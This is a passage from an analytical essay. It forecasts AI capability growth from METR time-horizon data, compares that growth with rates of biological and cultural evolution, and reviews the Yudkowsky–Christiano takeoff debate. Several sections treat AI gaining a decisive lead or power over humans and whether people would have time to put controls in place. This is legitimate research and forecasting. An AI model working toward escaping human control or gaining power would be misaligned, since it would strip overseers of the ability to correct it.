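| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

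In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore somewhat too high. The change is small compared with the ranges in the last column, and even smaller compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with these tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely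 noisy".

Three doubling times for this series are in circulation, and they differ mainly in where the count begins:

- since 2019: 196 days, or about seven months
- since 2023: 131 days, or a little over four months
- since 2024: 89 days, or about three months

Dror Poleg, a writer who tracks METR's results file, gives 188 and 129 days for the first two when models up to April 2026 are included. The estimate also depends on the tasks. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so changing the tasks alone made progress look noticeably faster.

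A separate measure supports the middle figure. Epoch's index combines many tests into one score. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on that index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's sample of models. Epoch puts the current pace at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At those rates, the 80% horizon doubles about every 4.3 and 3.7 months, respectively.

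METR released harder tasks on 20 November, along with the findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the main finding that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the earlier weakness in measuring long tasks remains.

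### Extrapolating to a month's work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time to reach a longer one is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, which gives:

- about 10 months at one doubling every 89 days
- about 14 months at one every four months
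- about 24 months at one every seven months

Counting from Mythos Preview in early 2026, AI would become able to do month-long tasks sometime between the start of 2027 and early 2028. The November result allows a rough check. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, about six months after METR tested Mythos Preview. The three rates predict horizons of about 66, 45 and 29 hours by then, compared with about 40 hours in a working week. The four-month rate fits best, though the starting figure of 16 hours was only a lower limit and METR had changed the tasks in between.

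The calculation assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without requiring difficulty to rise by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

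This affects the fastest of the three rates, the trend since 2024. GPT-4o, from that year, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the trend begins inside the flat stretch, where gains were probably easier to make, and this probably accounts for some of its speed. That is a reason to prefer the four-month figure for forecasting. Outside the flat stretch, Fithian found the relation close to linear, which gives no sign that the next doublings will be harder than the recent ones.

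It also assumes that month-long tasks are the same kind of work as shorter ones. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour work. Much of a person's work over a month is deciding what to do next, and METR's original tasks involve very little of that.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

An older measure of AI's speed is the time machines took to get from weak human play to the best human play in a game. This took about forty years in both draughts and chess. Programs played both at amateur level in the 1950s, and machines won the world draughts title in 1994 and beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go took nearly fifty years, from the first programs in the late 1960s to AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in 2016. Image recognition improved much faster. On ImageNet, a standard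 collection of labelled photographs, the best systems' error rate fell from about 16% in 2012 to under 5% in 2015, which was lower than a trained human labeller's.

AI improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and goals themselves. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Less than six months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions.

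ARC-AGI-3 tests the learning side of individual ability, since stored knowledge helps less in a game nobody has seen before. But the score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory of earlier moves. The gain came from the model's equipment, much as writing things down improves a person's arithmetic.

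Cases where AI has passed humans show that machines do not naturally stop improving at human level. They are weaker evidence of when AI will pass humans overall, because each involves one narrow activity with a clear score.

### Why real work may lag behind the tests

The time horizon drops sharply when the required success rate rises. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, at most about a quarter of its 50% horizon. An employer would hardly accept even 80%, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

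The discrepancy is larger for companies' own work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their researchers actually assign, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from Epoch's index to METR's scale gives horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam concludes that the famous charts may be right about the benchmark but are badly misleading about real work.

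Part of the discrepancy comes from the two sides timing different people. METR times people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If experts were a full ten times faster, about a threefold gap would remain at OpenAI and a fourfold gap at Google. The rest may be because real tasks are messy, with unclear goals and no program to check the answer.

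The comparison with apes depends most on whether the discrepancy between the benchmark and real work is stable. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, AI's performance on real work would stay 20 months behind its performance on the benchmark if both improved at the same rate. Naam argues that performance on real work is improving more slowly. At 80% success, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much less between June and October than the forecasts implied.

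OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at lower reliability. In March its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they can do at a given modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's slowest trend. Part of this gain may not be real, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. Still, the figures for lower and higher reliability can both be right if agents are completing more long tasks but remain unreliable at short ones.

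Models are weakest at judgment. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to estimate a reliable doubling time.

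Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study covered only two papers, and newer models have come out since July. According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff similarly credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

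A likely explanation is the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well, so developers need a quick way to tell good answers from bad. They can check programs and proofs quickly, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way. If it hasn't, AI could pull far ahead in some fields while humans keep a lead in others for years.

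### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

All the extrapolations so far assume a constant rate, but Bostrom expected progress to speed up once AI did much of the research itself. METR looked for this speedup at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase.

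Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

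Public data do not show the rate of progress doubling, which would cut a four-month doubling time to two months. METR's November figure is 3.6 months. Mowshowitz replies that the acceleration appears only if you include unreleased models that companies use internally. He may be right, in which case people outside the companies would see the change late.

### The split in forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In its fast version, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 it would complete tasks that take them more than a year. METR's horizon of about a working week is much shorter. The group has since revised its forecasts but still expects rapid progress. Its April 2026 update assumes that the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

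The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records, reports much later dates. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters.

Some of the difference comes from how the question is framed. The institute's definition requires AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by decades. The AI Futures Project starts with coding, where AI is strongest, and reasons that automated coders would speed up everything else. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether, and how soon, AI's skill at work that can be checked will carry over to work that requires judgment.

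Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast in January that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within two months she thought this much too conservative, and METR's November result is already near her upper figure. In August 2025 a reader of tdo's post took GPT-5's 25 minutes at 80% success as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which projected four hours by the end of that year. Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months late. But Naam finds that the same scenario overstated AI's abilities by more than a hundred times when measured against the work that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually hand over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert is probably underestimating progress by a wide margin.

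Neither group's date marks when AI would gain a decisive lead over humans. AI could gain power over humans while it is still worse than good professionals at some jobs, just as humans gained power over chimpanzees without matching their working memory. AI could also pass humans in every profession while people still controlled the computers it runs on.

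## How to compare speeds measured over millions of years and over months

Brains in the human lineage took millions of years to grow, while AI's time horizon doubles in months. Dividing one speed by the other suggests that AI is gaining on humans millions of times faster than humans gained on other apes. But this ratio can change more than a thousandfold depending on how one measures evolution, and it doesn't show whether the weaker party has time to respond.

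### Five million times faster

Biologists measure the speed of evolution in two units, both of which go back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In 1949 he proposed the *darwin*, which is change by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / time in millions of years

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average size of a trait, such as the length of a tooth, at the start and the end. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, it measures proportional change, so growth from 10 to 11 kilograms counts the same as growth from 100 to 110.

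Haldane also saw a case for counting time in generations and for comparing change with the variation inside a population, since natural selection works on that variation once per generation. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, prefers this second unit, which he had named the *haldane*:

rate in haldanes = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / (standard deviation of ln *x* × number of generations)

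In Gingerich's series of fossil skulls, brain volume grew by 0.416 log units per million years, or 0.416 darwins. At that rate, it doubles in about 1.7 million years. Gingerich converted this to haldanes, or standard deviations per generation, using a standard deviation of 0.10 from modern brains and a generation of 25 years. He got about 0.00011 haldanes.

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08, so the horizon grows at 2.08 million darwins, or five million times as fast as the brain grew. With METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, 196 and 89 days, the ratio would be about three million and seven million. The uncertainty about AI's rate is therefore modest, and most of the uncertainty in the comparison comes from the evolutionary rate.

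### Why measured rates fall as the interval lengthens

The figure of 0.00011 comes from a single straight line fitted to 3.2 million years of skulls. Gingerich also estimated that brains changed by 0.152 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is about 1,400 times higher. If brains had kept growing at that rate, all the growth in his record would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years. Most of the short-term changes must therefore have cancelled out over the three million years.

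Nobody has measured the brains of one fossil generation and then the next, so 0.152 is an extrapolation. Gingerich compared skulls from every pair of dates in his series, plotted the 4,747 resulting rates against the time between the dates, and extended the trend down to one generation. The estimate drops when he first averages the skulls within each 100,000 years, and drops again when he smooths those averages. Each estimate makes AI look faster by a different factor:

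| Treatment of the skulls | Standard deviations per generation | The same rate in darwins | AI's time horizon grows faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through the whole record | 0.00011 | 0.4 | 5 million times |
| Averaged and smoothed | 0.003 | 12 | 170,000 times |
| Averaged over 100,000 years | 0.009 | 36 | 58,000 times |
| No averaging | 0.152 | 610 | 3,400 times |

A breeding experiment with mice shows that the interval matters more when a trait wanders up and down than when it changes steadily in one direction. The geneticist D. S. Falconer bred six lines of mice for large size, six for small size and six with no selection, over 23 generations. Gingerich reanalysed the results and found that the lines bred for large size changed by an average of 0.111 standard deviations per generation, with almost the same rate when measured over intervals of two or three generations. In the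 unselected lines, where size went up and down, the measured rate fell about sevenfold for every tenfold increase in the interval. The hominin record is closer to the unselected mice, with a fall of about fivefold.

AI's time horizon changes more like the size of mice bred for size. Companies keep working to lengthen it, and METR's trend follows the leading models, so a weak new model doesn't lower it. Its growth rate therefore depends much less on the length of the interval measured. Comparing it with brains means comparing steady growth with change that often stalled or reversed.

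Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in evolutionary rates over longer intervals is biological. Evolution may really have sped up, which would make rates measured over short, recent intervals higher. Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, doubt this because short intervals deep in the fossil record also give high rates. They add that a rate in darwins or haldanes describes the underlying speed only if the trait changes steadily in one direction. Hansen's *Three modes of evolution* (2024) reports that changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand.

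Simple arithmetic could explain much of why rates measured over longer intervals are lower. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so if the amount doesn't depend on the time, an interval ten times longer must give a rate ten times lower. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, found the same pattern even for changes within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish, where evolution had no time to accumulate. They conclude that falling rates are nearly inevitable, and that researchers learn more by plotting the amount of change against time.

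In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) attribute the higher rates found over shorter intervals to measurement error. A 2% error in measuring an animal looks like evolution at about 20,000 darwins if the two measurements are a year apart, but only 0.02 darwins if they are a million years apart. To test this explanation, they randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in a large set of body-size data. If the pattern were mainly biological, shuffling should have destroyed it, but models fitted to the shuffled data still explained 85.6% of the variation in rates on average, compared with 86.9% for a model fitted to the real data.

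Their result is a reason to distrust the figure of 0.152. Gingerich's 233 skulls come from 98 dates, so many dates have only one or two skulls. Two people from the same village can easily differ in brain size by a standard deviation, so some of the apparent change between nearby dates is probably variation between individuals.

The best interval depends on the question. The low long-term rate is appropriate for finding how long the human lead took to open, because that depends on the net change over the whole period. Falconer's mice are a better guide to how fast a species could respond to a new threat, because they show what evolution can do under strong selection in one direction. Dividing AI's speed by the long-term rate therefore doesn't show how much faster AI is than a species' possible response.

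### Brain volume and task length have no common scale

Even with perfect data over identical intervals, the comparison would be between brain volume and task length. Both can double, but there is no basis for treating a doubling of one as equal to a doubling of the other. A doubling of brain volume also does not imply a doubling of ability.

The darwin has this problem even within one animal. If a skull doubles in length, width and height, its volume grows eightfold. Since ln 8 is three times ln 2, the volume evolves three times as fast as the length when measured in darwins. Gingerich recommends haldanes partly because they do not depend on the choice between length and volume. But calculating a haldane requires generations and a population of varying individuals, and neither has an obvious counterpart in a handful of AI models.

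The choice of scale matters just as much for AI. Epoch's capability index rises by about 14 points a year. From a score of 150, for example, that is a gain of about 9%, or 89,000 darwins, which makes AI progress look 23 times slower than the time horizon does. Epoch could add 100 points to every score without changing how the models rank, and progress would then look slower still. The figure of five million depends on measuring AI in working hours and apes in millilitres of brain volume.

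### Pots, arrowheads and the speed of culture

A fairer test would measure two things in the same way over the same intervals. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, did this for human technology and animal bodies. He found that people had long assumed culture evolves faster than biology on only anecdotal evidence, and some examples go against the assumption. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the beaks of Galápagos finches change from year to year.

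Perreault collected 573 rates of change in artefacts from the archaeological literature, each for a single dimension, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots, the depth of pit-houses or the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory experiments and populations that people had disturbed. He used darwins because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and because artefacts such as pottery have no clear generation length. He treated growth and shrinkage the same.

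The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but the two sets covered different intervals. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set showing how the rate fell as the interval lengthened, allowing for the fact that some studies supplied many more rates than others. He could then compare the two lines at any chosen interval:

| Interval | Artefacts | Animals | Artefacts faster by |
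|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins | 76,104 darwins | no difference |
| One year | 21,989 darwins | 14,707 darwins | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins | 61 darwins | 5.7 times |

Over one year, a typical artefact changed by about 2.2% and a typical animal trait by about 1.5%. Over a thousand years, the figures were 42% and 6%. Culture changed faster in both cases, but how much faster depended on the interval. If measurement errors inflate short-interval rates, as O'Meara and Beaulieu think, the one-year figures are the least reliable, because a 1.5% error would be enough to produce all of the change in a typical animal trait.

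Perreault found that the rates of change archaeologists measure are also lower for older periods, because they usually have to measure those periods over longer intervals. This could partly explain why technology seems to have changed so slowly in the distant past. The same effect probably accounts for some of the contrast between the slow rise of early humans and the fast rise of AI.

By these figures, AI's time horizon grows only about 140 times as fast as the typical animal trait measured over one year. It grows just over three times as fast as the fastest-changing artefact in the sample, an iron or steel projectile point from Saskatchewan whose length changed at 614,969 darwins. This small ratio does not mean that projectile points nearly kept up with AI.

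Changes in artefact dimensions show how quickly people can alter what they make, which is useful evidence about adaptation but poor evidence about growth in capability. A pipe's stem can become narrower without the pipe working any better, and a dagger can become far more effective when smiths switch from bronze to steel, even if its length stays the same. Perreault says it is unclear whether his results extend to social norms, institutions and political structures, or how they compare with the performance of modern information technology, and a comparison between humans and AI depends on all of these.

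Perreault's sample may also miss the fastest changes. When the artefacts at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the local people adopted a new technique or newcomers replaced them. He used only cases where the population seemed continuous, which would tend to exclude abrupt changes.

### Whether modern culture is faster

Lambert and colleagues (2020) looked at recent culture, where the records are much better. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* describes their data:

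- 17,094 songs from the American charts, 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950 to 2010
- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960 to 2008

The researchers tracked scores of traits in each set, such as loud guitars in the songs and engine power in the cars, and compared how fast these changed with how fast traits changed in Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. The cultural traits generally changed about as fast as the animal ones. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, says that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same."

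This seems to contradict Perreault, who found that artefacts changed 50% faster than animals over a year. But Lambert and his co-authors chose animals that biologists had studied in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades. They think those animals evolve at close to the upper limit for natural populations, so matching their speed doesn't mean that culture changes slowly. They also accept that some technologies may change faster than organisms. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isnt evolving that quickly* quotes them attributing the lack of long-term change to "the action of some constraining force". In music, listeners like what they already know, so musicians who stray too far lose their audience.

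*Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (Schneider and Gros, 2019) found the opposite trend in pop music by measuring how albums moved through the charts. For most of the period, a number-one album took more than a month to reach the top, but now an album either enters at number one or never gets there. The number of albums reaching the top each year rose from about a dozen to about 40. Music can therefore sound much the same as it did decades ago while albums come and go faster than they used to. Leroi's question about the feeling that culture moves quickly, "relative to what?", is a good one (quoted in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?*, 2020).

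### Years, generations and rounds of response

Measuring speed in generations instead of years can change the answer as much as choosing a different trait. If a new AI model every six months counts as a generation, AI's time horizon doubles one and a half times per generation at the four-month rate, while the human brain took about 67,000 generations to double once. AI is then 100,000 times faster when measured in generations, compared with five million times faster when measured in years.

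Perreault measured rates of change in both generations and calendar time. Assuming a human generation of 20 years, culture changed faster per generation than animal bodies did at every interval, including intervals shorter than a human generation. He used calendar time for his main comparison because he wanted to know how well culture and biology could keep pace with something that affects both, such as a changing climate. A drought lasts as many years for elephants as for mice, although mice go through many more generations during it.

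The same reasoning applies to a party that faces a stronger one. Its danger runs on calendar time, but its own speed determines how much it can do before the danger arrives. A useful clock therefore counts rounds of response, each lasting one response time. With *W* again for the time until the gap would become decisive and *r* for the response time, both counted from the same moment:

rounds of response available = *W* / *r*

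The years cancel out in this ratio, and its formula includes neither brain volume nor task length. If the ratio is below one, the defence comes too late. The short-window argument amounts to the claim that the ratio will be below one for the most important controls.

A gap that opens faster can still have the better ratio, as two invented cases show. Snakes on one island gradually become better climbers and can reach every nest after 5,000 years, but the birds would need 20,000 years to evolve the habit of nesting on offshore rocks. On another island, newly arrived rats learn to raid every nest within ten years, but the birds copy one another and move to the rocks within two.

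In the second case, attackers need 20 years to break the code that protects the control systems of a country's dams, and engineers need 30 years to replace the equipment. Other attackers break the code in a messaging app within a year, but its makers can send every user a new version within a month.

| Invented case | Time until the gap is decisive | Response time | Rounds available |
|---|---|---|---|
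| Birds and snake | 5,000 years | 20,000 years | 0.25 |
| Birds and rats | 10 years | 2 years | 5 |
| Dams | 20 years | 30 years | 0.67 |
| Messaging app | 1 year | 1 month | 12 |

The rats gain on the birds 500 times faster than the snake does, and attackers succeed against the app 20 times faster than against the dams. In both cases, the gap that grows faster is safer because the response to it is even faster.

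A ratio above one gives the weaker party a chance to defend itself but doesn't guarantee success, because its first defence may fail and it would then need time for a second. For the stricter standard of the argument from developing controls, the ratio is *s*/*r*, where *s* is again the time between one AI system and the next.

Speed still matters when the response time is fixed, because halving the window halves the number of rounds. But gorillas and humans have very different response times. If humans gained decisive power over gorillas in about 300 years, the gorillas had roughly 12 generations to evolve a defence. In that time, selection as effective as Falconer's would have shifted a trait such as body size by little more than one standard deviation, which would not protect gorillas against guns or forest clearing. If AI gained a decisive lead over humans in only five years, and people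 could put a working control in place in two, humans would have two and a half rounds, more than gorillas had through genetic change in 300 years.

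## Does the pace of human evolution predict the pace of AI?

Some people contrast AI with human evolution, arguing that evolution was slow and AI is fast, so humans will have less time to respond than the apes had. The count of response rounds already covers how much time people will have. Others treat human evolution as a precedent. They argue that humans rose suddenly by evolution's standards, after hundreds of millions of years in which no animal came close, so AI may rise suddenly too. Whether the precedent applies depends on why humans rose suddenly and whether the same cause is at work in AI.

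### What brain growth suggests about the cost of intelligence

The most detailed case for the precedent is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), by a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky asks what return a mind gets when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of neutrons come out late and slow the reaction down. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI that improves itself,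 *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. The outcome would depend on whether *k* exceeds 1 and how long each round takes.

Human evolution is part of Yudkowsky's evidence that the returns are high. He reasons as follows:

1. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size were all that mattered, humans would have appeared much sooner. Most of the difference must lie in how the brain processes information, which he calls its algorithms.
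2. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and spend the saving elsewhere, for example on the immune system.
3. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

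During human evolution, a fourfold increase in brain size was enough for large gains in intelligence. This rules out the view that every step up in intelligence requires many times more hardware than the last. Yudkowsky admits that we can learn very little from this about how much a larger brain increases intelligence.

He also argues from timing. If each improvement had been much harder than the one before, the later stages would have dragged on, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. One objection is that selection on brains may have intensified and hidden the rising difficulty. He answers with two formulas from population genetics, for a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*:

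chance that the mutation spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations it needs = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, which takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06% and the time is over two million years. If improvements to the brain had come to offer such a small advantage, evolution would almost have stopped. He allows for an exception where a slight gain in intelligence brings a disproportionately large reward, as when everyone competes for the cleverest mates.

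The fossils fit this argument only loosely. Yudkowsky describes brain growth as steady or gently accelerating, but Gingerich's later series shows no growth from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago. Brains have also shrunk since the ice age, which by Yudkowsky's logic suggests that the benefit of extra brain tissue eventually levelled off. He accepts in a footnote that this may have happened in very recent evolution.

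There is also a selection effect, because we could not be studying the evolution of intelligence if it had not happened. Yudkowsky imagines a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on every lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. A stage in the history of life could therefore have been very improbable even if it was short. But he thinks the stage from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to have been one of several improbable steps, because those would be spread roughly evenly over billions of years.

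He applies this to AI by assuming that whatever was easy for evolution will also be easy for engineers. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate forms are useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. Most of the brain was already in place by the time of *Homo erectus*, so he would be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*.

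AI developers have not followed that route. Their systems do extremely well at mathematics and poorly at some office work, a mix of abilities that resembles no stage of human evolution. Yudkowsky also mentions this possibility, saying that if progress did stall at the *erectus* level, he would conclude that someone had matched the ancestor's performance by a method that didn't generalise. In that case, the fossil record would be little help in estimating how long the remaining gap would take to close.

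### Whether the human gains could happen only once

Humans have better brains than chimpanzees, but they also have language and a far larger population. If language and population explain most of the difference in what the two species have achieved, an AI with a better mind than a human's might gain much less over humans than humans gained over chimpanzees. Vinding's "zero-to-one" difference is a version of this objection.

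Yudkowsky sets out at length the objection that almost all the benefit comes with first crossing the threshold. He replies that humans may have only just crossed it. They pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas AI systems might copy a complete skill from one to another or run thousands of copies of the best researcher. He adds that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if the objection were right.

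He then gives the counterargument, that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. If a group's output were simply its size times the share of knowledge its members pass on, then:

- 1,000 individuals who share 1% would beat 100 million who share nothing (10 against 0).
- 1,000 individuals who share everything would lose to 100 million who share 1% (1,000 against 1 million).

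On these assumptions, a few AI systems with perfect communication would not overtake humanity by that route, but a very large number might.

A related objection is that humans are already fully general thinkers. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the point about language, because some people never manage to understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

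He is willing to believe that humans crossed some thresholds, but strongly doubts that none are left. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that AI is about to cross one. He also concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that human ability is not the upper limit in that field. But they don't amount to a new threshold comparable to language, because the systems learned from mathematics that people had already written down.

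### Christiano's answer: evolution was not selecting for technology

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects continuous progress because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. The world should so look very different by the time the most powerful systems arrive. He thinks this pattern has held well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

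Christiano regards the comparison of humans with chimpanzees as the best argument against his view. If the last AI before human level were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and the next one would seem to arrive without warning. He answers that natural selection rewarded individuals for having more surviving offspring in the short term, not for being useful, and that the ability of human groups to outcompete chimpanzee groups was almost a lucky side effect. Nothing rewarded chimpanzees for doing science, even if science would eventually have helped their descendants. AI developers, however, try to make every system useful, including the weak ones. Christiano thought in 2018 that an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be nothing like a chimpanzee and would almost certainly give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

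In human technology, too, features that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly while the features people are working on improve steadily. If this explains what happened with humans, human evolution is weak evidence about whether intelligence itself improves in jumps.

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in* explains that such a rule is useful because it is hard to tell a real break from random noise in output data.

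In a written discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact. He argued that evolution can add only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change must have opened up many fields of activity at once. Because evolution produced this change without selecting for it, he concluded that such changes exist and that AI developers might find one too.

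He also doubted the intermediate stage in Christiano's forecast, which requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not general enough for anyone to build something far more powerful during those years. Regulation and slow adoption would hold back the economic effects of a weaker AI, so output might stay on trend until it was too late. Yudkowsky conceded that AI's path should look somewhat different from evolution's because AI developers are trying for generality. He accepted that GPT-3 and the game-playing system MuZero were already more general, in a shallow way, than animals at a similar stage.

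The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Christiano on the order of events, because useful but weaker systems came first. Agents at OpenAI now complete a good share of research tasks without help, although they are unreliable even at short ones. METR's time horizon has also risen without an obvious jump. The largest recent leap was on ARC-AGI-3. Christiano would expect abrupt change there because the test was new and developers had not previously been able to aim for it.

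None of this settles his test, because world output has not doubled in four years or in one. Yudkowsky also never denied that companies might make money from earlier systems. The two would disagree most about the last stage, which has not happened yet.

### Ngo's criticism and Shah's reply

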